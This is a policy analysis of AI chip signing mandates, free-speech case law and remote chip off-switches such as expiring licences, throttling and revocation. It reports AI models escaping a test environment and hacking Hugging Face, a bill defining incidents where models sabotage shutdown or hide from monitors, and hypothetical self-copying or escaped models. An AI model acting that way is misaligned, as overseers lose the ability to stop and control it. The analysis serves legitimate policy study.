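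The main complaint in this dispute was about stigma, since the watermark doesn't identify authors. A mandate that fully protected everyone's anonymity would still face this complaint.

### The case against mandatory signing

The argument that compulsory chip signatures would violate free speech has five premises:

1. What people express with the help of AI is speech.
2. Freedom of speech includes the freedom to speak anonymously.
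3. A signature from a person's own device weakens that anonymity.
4. Making people attach a label makes them speak.
5. Narrower measures could achieve the government's aims.

Opponents don't need all of these. They can argue that signing threatens anonymity without claiming that a label is forced speech, or they can object to the label as forced speech even if it reveals nothing about the speaker. Either way, they have to show that AI-assisted expression is speech, and their case is much stronger if narrower measures would work.

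The satirist decided to mock the minister, chose how, and published the result. She used the model as a tool, like a word processor. A sceptic could object that a machine has no opinions to protect. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The sceptic's objection is stronger for output that nobody meant to communicate, such as a frame in a video game or a message between two programs. A mandate that covered only such output would raise few free-speech problems, but it would be useless against forgers.

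American law firmly supports a right to anonymity. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people who produced and distributed it. Manuel Talley had handed out leaflets calling for a boycott of businesses that discriminated in hiring. The city defended the ordinance as a way to trace fraud, false advertising and libel, and supporters of chip signatures might make a similar argument. But the Court noted that the ordinance covered all handbills, not only fraudulent, false or libelous ones.

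*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) is an even closer precedent. Margaret McIntyre used her home computer to write a leaflet against a school tax, and signed some copies only as "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100. The Court ruled 7–2 in her favour because a limit on anonymous political speech must be narrowly tailored to an overriding public interest, and Ohio had other laws against election lies.

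But neither ruling made anonymity absolute. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that states may generally disclose who signed a referendum petition. European law can require a state to make identification possible. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the person responsible. The European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had failed to protect the boy. A government can fairly cite that case against a design that makes tracing impossible, but it doesn't follow that every picture must carry the means of tracing the person who made it.

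### Naming the tool without naming the speaker

Supporters of marking have a good answer to both leaflet cases, because Los Angeles and Ohio required names and an AI label need not include one. Anthropic's watermark identifies a writer only as one of Claude's users. The Commission goes further by telling companies not to process the creator's details when they mark content. This answer mostly works for the European and Californian laws, and a challenge based on anonymity alone would probably fail. It works less well for China, where the log can identify the user even if the label does not.

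This answer doesn't work for an ordinary chip signature. A company's key covers everyone who uses its service, but a graphics card's key identifies one card, which usually has one owner. If a register links cards to owners, the signature works like the name and address on Talley's handbill, except that the reader has to look them up. A law that simply doesn't require identifying details isn't enough either. In the scenarios that WITNESS wrote about Content Credentials, default settings that no law required put names into files. A legislature that relies on this answer would therefore have to forbid identifying details and choose one of the schemes that hide which chip signed.

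Anonymous speakers can often be traced through their internet addresses already, as supporters of a signing duty could point out. But American courts generally require someone who wants to unmask a critic to show first that there is a real legal claim, and the critic may get a chance to object. An official with a chip register could trace a speaker without showing a claim or giving the speaker that chance.

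A signature that only a court could open would be harder to judge. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado rule that made people collecting petition signatures wear name badges. The collectors also had to file sworn statements with the state that gave their names, but the Court noted that these, unlike the badges, did not expose them while they were trying to persuade a stranger. An encrypted identity falls in between, because it is attached to the speech but hidden from the audience. Whether the law could require one would probably depend on who could open it and on what grounds.

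### When a label becomes forced speech

American law also protects people from having to express someone else's message. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a man for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. An AI label is different because it states a fact about the product, and governments routinely require labels of that kind.

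The leading case on such facts is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information, holding that a state may make advertisers disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. An AI company selling a service could well fall under this lenient test. The satirist isn't selling anything, so a duty placed on her, or on a chip she owns, would probably face a stricter test.

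*Kohls v. Bonta* concerned a law that required speakers to label their own AI parodies. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed a law against deceptive AI content about election candidates, which allowed parody only with a label in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. On Kohls's video the label would have filled the screen. That October a federal judge blocked most of the law, finding the label too burdensome even under *Zauderer*, but left in place a duty to disclose AI in audio-only content. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

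A hidden signature takes up no room on the screen, so a court might see it as more like a serial number than a slogan. That is a strong reply to the free-speech objection, but under both the Chinese rules and the American bill, platforms that find a hidden mark must show users a visible notice. A chip's hidden signature could therefore lead to a visible label beside a joke.

The label also has to be true. "Made or processed with AI" is accurate for a letter translated by AI, but "AI-generated" suggests that no person wrote the original. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot be used to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A legislature that required "made or processed with AI" would considerably weaken the forced-speech objection, though readers may well take both phrases to mean the same thing.

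### Whether narrower measures would work

Courts differ in how they test whether a restriction on speech goes too far. American courts apply their strictest test to laws that single out speech for its content. Such a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it has to. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society, meaning it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate to it. South Korea's Constitutional Court asks whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

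From 2007, South Korea's real-name rule required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, mainly to reduce abusive comments. According to the regulator's figures, abusive comments fell from 13.9 per cent of the total to 13 per cent in the year after the rule began. Even that small fall might have had other causes, since the figures compare two years rather than websites with and without the rule.

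The rule also had drawbacks. Some users moved to foreign sites, and in 2009 Google switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube to avoid checking identities. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million people from a Korean internet company. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012, finding that illegal posts had not fallen meaningfully and that the harm to anonymous speech outweighed the benefit. But it let a narrower real-name rule for comments on news sites during election campaigns stand until 2021.

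In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered Russia's order that the messaging service Telegram help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram had replied that it could not do so without weakening encryption for all its users, and the court held that a duty with that effect was disproportionate. The court based its ruling on the right to private life, not free speech, but the reasoning applies fairly well to a mandate that makes millions of chips sign everything in order to find thousands of forgers.

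A legislature can take several narrower measures. It can punish fraud and sexual deepfakes directly, require large AI providers to mark their output, as the EU and California do, encourage cameras to sign real recordings, and let judges order companies to hand over account records. A supporter of chip signing would reply that a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it works about as well, and that none of these works against a forger who runs a downloaded model at home. The EU's rule does cover open-source AI systems, but users can delete the code that adds the mark.

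That reply identifies a real gap, but the government would still have to show that chip signatures would close it. China's experience suggests this would be hard to show. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (ocpl, 2026), which reviews ten months of enforcement, found that unlabelled AI videos still circulated after repeated campaigns and that sellers openly offered to remove visible labels. Taking a screenshot removed the hidden labels, and it would also remove an attached chip signature. Platforms that looked for other signs of AI also flagged human work, so some artists streamed themselves drawing to prove that the work was their own.

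European judges might be more lenient than this suggests. The court that decided *Podchasov* accepted Germany's SIM card register in 2020, even though there is little evidence that registering SIM cards reduces crime. A European government could argue that a chip register with only basic details is no worse. On present evidence, an American court would probably strike down a broad mandate for traceable signatures, while a European court could uphold it or strike it down. Both would be more likely to accept a rule requiring AI companies to add a hidden mark that identifies only the tool.

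### Four hard cases

The satirist has little to fear from Article 50. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything, even deepfakes they post on social media. If she began to earn a regular income from her pictures, the Commission would treat her as a professional, and she would have to label deepfakes, meaning content that could pass for real. But an evidently satirical work needs only a label that doesn't spoil it, and a cartoonish minister on a throne may not count as a deepfake. Under the full mandate, however, the minister's office could get her name from the picture. She would then be in much the same position as McIntyre, and her challenge to the mandate would be about as strong as anyone's.

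Suppose a man who can no longer type dictates his essays to an AI program, which turns his halting phrases into full sentences and can read them aloud in a copy of his voice. The Commission exempts assistive technology that only transforms what a disabled person is trying to communicate. But a chip can't distinguish his program from one that invents essays, and would sign the output of both. If Claude wrote out the sentences, it would choose most of the words, so the watermark could be as strong as in a text it had written unprompted. Readers might then dismiss his work as a machine's. The mandate could let him apply for an exemption, but he would have to disclose his disability to get it, and an unsigned essay from a chip known to sign everything could also reveal his disability. A label such as "processed with AI" would help him somewhat, but leaving text out of the mandate would help him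 more.

A translated witness statement is different because the reader has good reason to want the label. Suppose a woman describes a police beating in Dari, and her lawyer uses AI to translate the statement into English. The court should know that a machine translated it, since one wrong verb could change who hit whom. The Commission exempts translations from marking. A chip would mark this one, but the mark wouldn't show whether AI had translated the account or made it up, and the other side's lawyer could exploit that. The court would learn far more from the original recording and a signed note from her lawyer naming the program. If the translation ran on the witness's own phone, a traceable signature could also help the police find her before the hearing.

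A mandate would have its strongest legal basis in cases like that of the man who imitates a grandson's voice to get money from the grandmother. He has no free-speech defence, because the law doesn't protect fraud. The Commission's guidelines require AI providers to mark realistic copies of a real person's voice, and the judge in *Kohls* kept the audio disclosure requirement when he blocked the rest of the law. But a live phone call carries only sound, so a signature attached to a file would never reach the grandmother. A watermark in the voice itself might reach her, if his program added one and her phone could detect it.

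## How an AI chip can be shut down from a distance

Signatures and a register would help an authority find people, and an off-switch would let it stop their machines. People use "kill switch" for five powers that work differently. A government can order an AI company to stop a model. It can send a chip a command to stop. It can require a chip licence and then decline to renew it. It can slow a chip down, or "throttle" it. Finally, it can have the issuer revoke the certificate behind a chip's signatures, which leaves the chip running but makes its signatures worthless.

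| Power | What it stops | Who or what carries it out | Does it reach an offline chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop a model | One company's model, for some or all users | The company | No |
| Stop command | The whole chip | The chip, when the message arrives | No |
| Expiring licence | The whole chip, or certain uses of it | The chip, when no renewal arrives | Yes |
| Throttling | Part of the chip's speed | The chip | Only if the trigger is on the chip, such as an expired licence |
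| Certificate revocation | Trust in the chip's signatures | The issuer, and whoever checks its list | Yes |

### Orders to stop a model

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its experimental models had left their test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to slow or shut down an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

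The draft they prepared for the US House of Representatives is narrower. DHS could give an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had already happened. Such an incident occurs when a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, pursues a goal that nobody intended, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

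The bill would cover a system only if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offered it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would update these definitions every year, so it could widen them without a new vote in Congress. But an update could not remove the exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use, which protects the satirist.

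Every covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. DHS would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an older version. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would save the model's weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had obeyed. Ordinary violations could cost it up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency rules up to $20 million a day.

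A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If DHS didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Its customers would get a notice where practicable, but the bill gives them no appeal of their own.

That matters most for the power to suspend accounts. The company would have to be able to suspend any user whom it or DHS identified as likely to break the law, or merely the company's terms of service. The text lets DHS order a suspension only after a covered incident, but the company would have the tool at all times.

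The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast, a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others, but the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against an intrusion. He also expected companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

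On November 26 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive on January 3. House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Both men reject a general slowdown of AI, so support for this bill is little evidence of support for an off-switch in every chip.

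An order to a company can't stop a model that people have already downloaded. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, where cloud companies can't monitor them. The bill can't reach the satirist's image model or a dangerous model that someone has stolen and moved to other machines. Stopping either would require control over the chips.

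### Why a stop command is unreliable

The obvious way to stop a chip is for the authority to send it a signed command. The chip checks the signature and halts. This can take less than a second if the command arrives.

A chip's owner can block a remote stop command. If a smuggler keeps 1,000 chips in a warehouse and disconnects it from the internet, the command never arrives, and the chips can run for years. An owner who needs the internet could stay connected and filter out the commands.

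*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless someone keeps giving permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and three colleagues, 2025) concludes that this is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. If the smuggler's chips need a new licence every 12 hours, cutting the cable also cuts off the renewals, so the chips stop within 12 hours of the last one, without anyone needing to know where they are.

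Honest owners can still keep their chips offline by carrying the licence request out of the building on a storage device and bringing the licence back the same way, which is why researchers call the method offline licensing.

An expiring licence stops a chip more slowly than a stop command that gets through. A chip with a 30-day licence could keep running for almost 30 days after the authority decided to stop it. Shorter licences reduce the delay, but every honest owner then has to ask for permission more often.

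### How an expiring licence works

Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, all over the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or passing data from one place to another. It also keeps a counter, the usage allowance, which works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, each block's allowance is zero, and the block does not do its part of the work.
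2. The block generates a random number *r*, 128 bits long. The chip collects these numbers from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each number with its secret key *s*. The result, *L* = Sign(*s*, *r*), is the licence.
4. The block runs the check Verify(*p*, *r*, *L*), using the authority's public key *p*, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. If the check succeeds, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
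5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops working until it gets another licence.

Unlike a chip that signs its output, this chip needs only the public key, so it has no secret for anyone to steal. The large number of blocks matters because a fault in any one part spoils the whole computation, so an owner gains nothing by unlocking a single block. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

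The random number prevents an owner from using an old licence twice, since a licence fits only the number that the authority signed. This would fail if a block happened to generate a number that some block had used before. Petrie's example has 1,000 blocks on each of 1,000,000 chips, with two licences a day for five years:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10¹² licences

There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible numbers. The chance that a new number matches any of the earlier ones is therefore

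3.65 × 10¹² ÷ 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

The paper gives 36 × 10¹² licences and a chance of 10⁻²⁵. Both figures are ten times too high, but correcting them doesn't change the conclusion. Even the chance that any two of the 3.65 trillion numbers match is only about 2 in 100 trillion.

In the same example, the authority would have to sign two billion numbers a day, or about 23,000 every second. Ordinary servers can do that, but a million chips would depend on them day and night.

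Petrie designed the blocks for AI accelerators, which run for months at a time. A home computer's owner switches it off at night, and every restart sets the allowance back to zero. If the satirist's graphics card had these blocks, she would need a new licence each morning before she could use it. The authority would learn when she started her computer, unless the system hid who was requesting the licence. A version for homes could store the unused allowance, but that would add parts to the design.

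The random numbers don't show which chip they came from, so an authority that wanted to refuse one person would need another way to tell whose numbers it had received, such as a separate identity key and the chip register. To pause every chip, it could stop signing. A licence system without a register could therefore enforce a general pause, but it would work poorly for punishing an individual.

Licences can also limit how much computation a chip does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the source of the "Global Compute Pause Button", proposes giving each chip a budget of operations. When the chip has used up its budget, it stops or becomes very slow until the authority approves more. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the training would take about 12 days at full speed. If each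 licence covered one day's work at that speed, the company would need about a dozen licences, and the authority could stop the training by refusing any one of them.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could require a licence for very large training runs and do everything else without one. The authority would grant the licence after an audit. But the same equipment could become more intrusive. Petrie mentions future licences that would let a chip run only certain models or approved programs, and blocks that would keep a signed log of what the chip had computed.

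### Slowing a chip down

Throttling a chip is less drastic than shutting it down, and it can be selective. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) looked for ways to slow an AI model with little effect on the chip's other work. With colleagues at Princeton University, they simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and restricted ten parts of its memory system one at a time.

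A language model first reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece. The simulation showed that these two phases depend on different parts of the chip. When the researchers cut the main on-chip memory store, the L2 cache, to an eighth of its size, reading became 80 per cent slower and writing only 3 per cent slower. When they made each request to the cache take eight times as long, writing became 80 per cent slower and reading 3 per cent. An authority that wanted to slow a whole conversation would have to do both. At a fifth of its normal speed, a model would take 50 seconds to write an answer that usually takes ten.

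Even the slowest restriction took full effect in about 80,000 clock cycles, which is about 57 microseconds at the A100's speed (the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds is roughly a thousand times too long). Six other programs, for tasks such as scientific calculation and graphics, slowed far less than the language model. The main exception was a physics simulation that relied on one of the same kinds of memory. Switching off some of the chip's processing cores, however, slowed nearly everything.

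These results cover running a model, not training one, and nobody has built the chip. Ma and Forzani also leave open what would trigger the slowdown. The chip might detect dangerous behaviour by itself, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably, or an outside authority might send a signed command. An owner could block that command just as easily as a stop command. Slowing the chip when its licence expires would avoid this problem.

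Ma and Forzani had in mind an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Slowing such a system fivefold could give people time to react, but it would do much less to stop a forger who needs one recording of a grandson's voice and can wait a few more minutes for it. The satirist can wait for her picture too, so throttling would harm her less than shutdown, but it might still disrupt her games and video editing.

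Nvidia has already sold chips with a crude form of selective throttling. In 2021 it released gaming cards that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, so that cryptocurrency miners would leave the cards to gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia published a test version of its own software that accidentally removed the limit.

### How revocation can silence someone

Revocation needs no new circuits. How much it would hurt the satirist depends on what websites do with pictures that lack a valid signature. If websites publish them without comment, she loses little. If they add a warning, fewer people may believe or share her work. If they refuse such pictures, she can't publish AI-assisted work there at all, even though no court has banned it and her computer still works. She could print the pictures or send them to friends, but she would lose most of her audience.

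The marking laws in the EU, China and California do not require websites to reject unsigned pictures. But a government that had made every chip sign its output might well seek such a rule, because otherwise forgers could remove their signatures. Websites might also adopt the rule themselves to avoid fines. If a website then rejected the satirist's picture, it would look like routine moderation, and she might not find out that an official had asked the issuer to revoke her certificate. She could get around the block by borrowing a friend's computer, unless the issuer revoked that computer's certificate too.

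### What exists today

AI companies can already withdraw a model from their own servers or close an account, and issuers can revoke certificates. Methods that act on the chip itself are much less advanced.

The closest product to a chip licence was Intel On Demand. Starting with its fourth generation of Xeon server processors, Intel built in extra circuits that customers could activate by buying a permanent or usage-based licence. Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (February 2024) cited it as an example of chips that a company could control remotely. But the scheme now seems to have ended. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the scheme's public code on November 10, 2025, and removed most of the documents from its website. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* mentions complaints that customers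 had to pay twice for circuits they already owned. On Demand is also a limited precedent for remote shutdown, because it unlocked optional features and a processor without a licence kept working.

Ansari notes that the H100 chip already has counters for operations, memory use and power, and that engineers could add limits set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined owner, since software can reach the counters and Nvidia designed them to find faults. This option might suit domestic rules for cooperative cloud companies.

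Petrie's security blocks are only a proposal, and the Princeton throttles have run only in a simulator. In April 2026 Ansari described tamper-resistant metering as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread. On that estimate, they would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if the leading firms started today. A licence enforced by firmware could be ready sooner, which is why Petrie has proposed one, but it would be easier to defeat.

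Meanwhile, companies would keep buying chips without an off-switch. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, the stock of chips without a switch would grow between 3.5-fold and 28-fold during the development period. If a rule then required every new chip to have a switch, the older chips would provide only about 4 per cent of all computing power four years later. But those that had not broken or been scrapped could still do everything they could when the rule began.

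The growth in computing power helps supporters who want to control the most capable future models, because those models will probably need the newest chips. It doesn't help against deepfakes, because a graphics card bought in 2026 may still work in 2036 and will make a fake voice as well as it does now.

### The case for an off-switch

Supporters of licensing can point to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Gomes, one network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Tracking might have shown that the chips were missing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the Chip Security Act, wants to tag every exported chip "so we can tell what country it goes to", Eastland reports. But a government that knows its chips are in China can't send the police to collect them. If the chips needed a licence to keep working, they would soon be useless,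 and nobody would pay smugglers for them.

Phones provide some evidence that remote locks deter theft. In September 2013 Apple added a lock that makes a stolen iPhone unusable without its owner's password. Over the next 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York. Other things may have contributed, but thieves clearly have less reason to take a phone they can't sell. However, an iPhone's owner controls its lock, whereas under a chip mandate the authority would control the lock on each chip.

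Dangerous models are an even stronger argument for remote shutdown. Suppose someone steals a model that is very good at hacking and runs it on 5,000 chips in several countries. An order to the company that made the model would not stop it. Police in each country would have to find the right buildings and get permission to enter. A licensing authority could refuse to renew those chips' licenses or, if it couldn't identify the chips, pause every chip of the same type, seriously harming the people who depend on them. The same would apply if a model copied itself to other machines without human help. Ma and Forzani add that a capable model might disable safeguards that run as software on its own computer, but it could not rewrite the circuits underneath.

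An off-switch could also make a pause in AI development enforceable. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of training AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Governments might then agree within days that everyone should stop. Without control of the chips, each government would have to trust its rivals, and a company that kept going in secret could gain a decisive lead. With expiring licences, a laboratory that ignored the agreement would be unable to keep using its chips once their licences ran out. The switches would have to be in the chips before the emergency.

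A remote shutdown switch answers part of Guthrie's objection that a global pause would be hard to enforce because China would not stop. A switch in American-designed chips would stop those chips anywhere, including those smuggled into China. It would not stop chips that China designs and makes itself unless the Chinese government agreed to put switches in them, and that government would be very unlikely to let Washington alone decide when they ran. Ansari argues that hardware controls are feasible for now because so few companies can make advanced chips, but that this period is ending.

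## What could happen if a shutdown power were abused, stolen or used by mistake

Supporters of an off-switch can also point to the remote locking of farm machines stolen by Russian troops. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister) reports that the troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol in spring 2022. They moved some more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then couldn't start them because someone had locked them remotely. The account relies on one unnamed contact, who did not say who had locked the machines and who thought the thieves had already found consultants to get around the lock. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) adds that the thieves could still sell the parts. It also reports that critics of John Deere worry that a company able to stop a stolen tractor could stop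 a farmer's own tractor for any reason.

An off-switch in AI chips would have the same drawback. The harm it could do depends on who gets to use it.

### A government and its opponents

Suppose a government with the full mandate faces protests a week before an election. Its officials look up the chips that two newspapers and the satirist own, and the licensing authority stops renewing their licences. This takes no police raid or court order. If the licences last 12 hours, the newspapers' machines stop before the next morning. The owners can sue, but a ruling after the vote won't help them much. They may not know at first that anyone acted against them, since a refused renewal looks much like a technical fault.

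Governments already do something similar with the internet. Egypt's government ordered internet providers to cut the country off in January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, and kept most of it offline for about five days. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. But a blackout also cuts off banks, shops and the government's own supporters, so it is expensive, everyone notices it, and the government has a reason to end it. Stopping 40 chips that belong to critics would cost a government almost nothing, and it could keep them off for years. Losing an AI chip is much less serious than losing the internet, though, because the newspapers could still report, print and telephone.

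Under a narrow mandate, most critics of a government would rent time on chips shared with thousands of other customers. A government that wanted to cut them off would find it easier to order the cloud company to close their accounts than to shut down the chips.

### An exporting state and foreign users

Foreign owners have less protection, because they can't vote out the government that controls the switch and may struggle to challenge it in court. If Washington held the licensing key for every Nvidia chip in a small allied country, it could threaten to stop renewals during a trade dispute, and the threat alone might win concessions. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman calls chip tracking with remote shutdown an enormous transfer of power to America, and compares it with the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence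 data that the United States could withhold, although it has no kill switch, despite rumours.

In June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from two advanced AI models without using any mechanism in a chip. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute. He got his last answer at 9:57 p.m. and an error message at 9:59, less than five hours after the order.

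The order was a letter to a single company, Anthropic. It required the company to get a licence before any export or transfer of the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the letter. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this use of export-control law as unprecedented.

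Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon believed the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

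On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the situation a fragile truce.

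Supporters of an off-switch can fairly say that governments already have much of the power its opponents fear. The letter took effect within five hours, faster than most expiring licences would, but it reached only two models on one company's servers. Anthropic's older models kept working, and customers could go to a competitor the same evening. An order that stopped the chips would have taken away every model that ran on them. As the company that had to carry out the order, Anthropic could also publish its objections and negotiate. With a chip licence, the authority wouldn't need a company's cooperation.

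The case also matters for a government's power over domestic opponents, because the order went to an American company. Zafar (2026) points out in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No public evidence shows that the order was a reprisal, and a jailbreak is at least a plausible reason for concern. But when a government keeps its order secret, outsiders can't easily tell a security measure from a punishment. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

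### Nvidia's dispute with China

Chinese officials have accused Nvidia of selling chips with an off-switch. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a less powerful AI chip made for China to comply with American export limits. About two weeks later, on July 31, China's internet regulator summoned the company, CTV News reports. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and provide supporting documents.

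In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator correctly said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* found no public evidence for the accusation. The regulator may have mistaken American proposals for finished products, since CNAS had published its design the year before. Beijing also had a reason to encourage doubts, because Chinese buyers who distrust Nvidia are likely to turn to Huawei. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

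Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, gave a longer answer in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should never have them, because a built-in switch would be a gift to hackers and a single point of failure that owners couldn't remove. He rejected the comparison some people make with features that find or erase a lost phone, because those are optional and the user controls them. He compared a kill switch instead to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

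Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. It takes in billions of dollars a quarter in China, according to CPO Magazine, and foreign buyers will be wary of a chip that Washington can shut down. The magazine suggests that Reber was addressing American lawmakers, who were considering the Chip Security Act, at least as much as Beijing. Reber's arguments may still be right, but his denial is no more independent than the regulator's accusation.

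Nvidia has also been less committed to its customers' control over their chips than his post suggests. It had already sold gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, and it now requires foreign cloud firms to install its location-checking tool. Both measures take some of the choice away from the owner, though neither is a remote kill switch.

### What the Clipper chip was and why it failed

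Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence service, designed it to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the block and listen to the call.

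A Clipper phone accepted a call only if this block seemed genuine. The receiving chip tested this with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out that 16 bits allow only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values, so a caller who tried random blocks would find one that passed after about 65,000 attempts on average. This took around 42 minutes on the equipment he tested. The caller could then use the government's strong encryption with a block that contained no information useful to investigators.

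Clipper would probably have failed anyway. The government encouraged manufacturers to use the chip but didn't require it, and few did. People could already download encryption software that gave no government a key, and foreign customers had little reason to buy phones that the US government could tap. According to CPO Magazine, the government ended the project in 1996.

Reber's comparison with Clipper holds best for foreign trust and for evasion. The people the government most wanted to listen to could get around Clipper, while its other users had to trust whoever kept the keys. Similarly, smugglers could disable a badly designed off-switch, while hospitals would still have to trust whoever controlled it.

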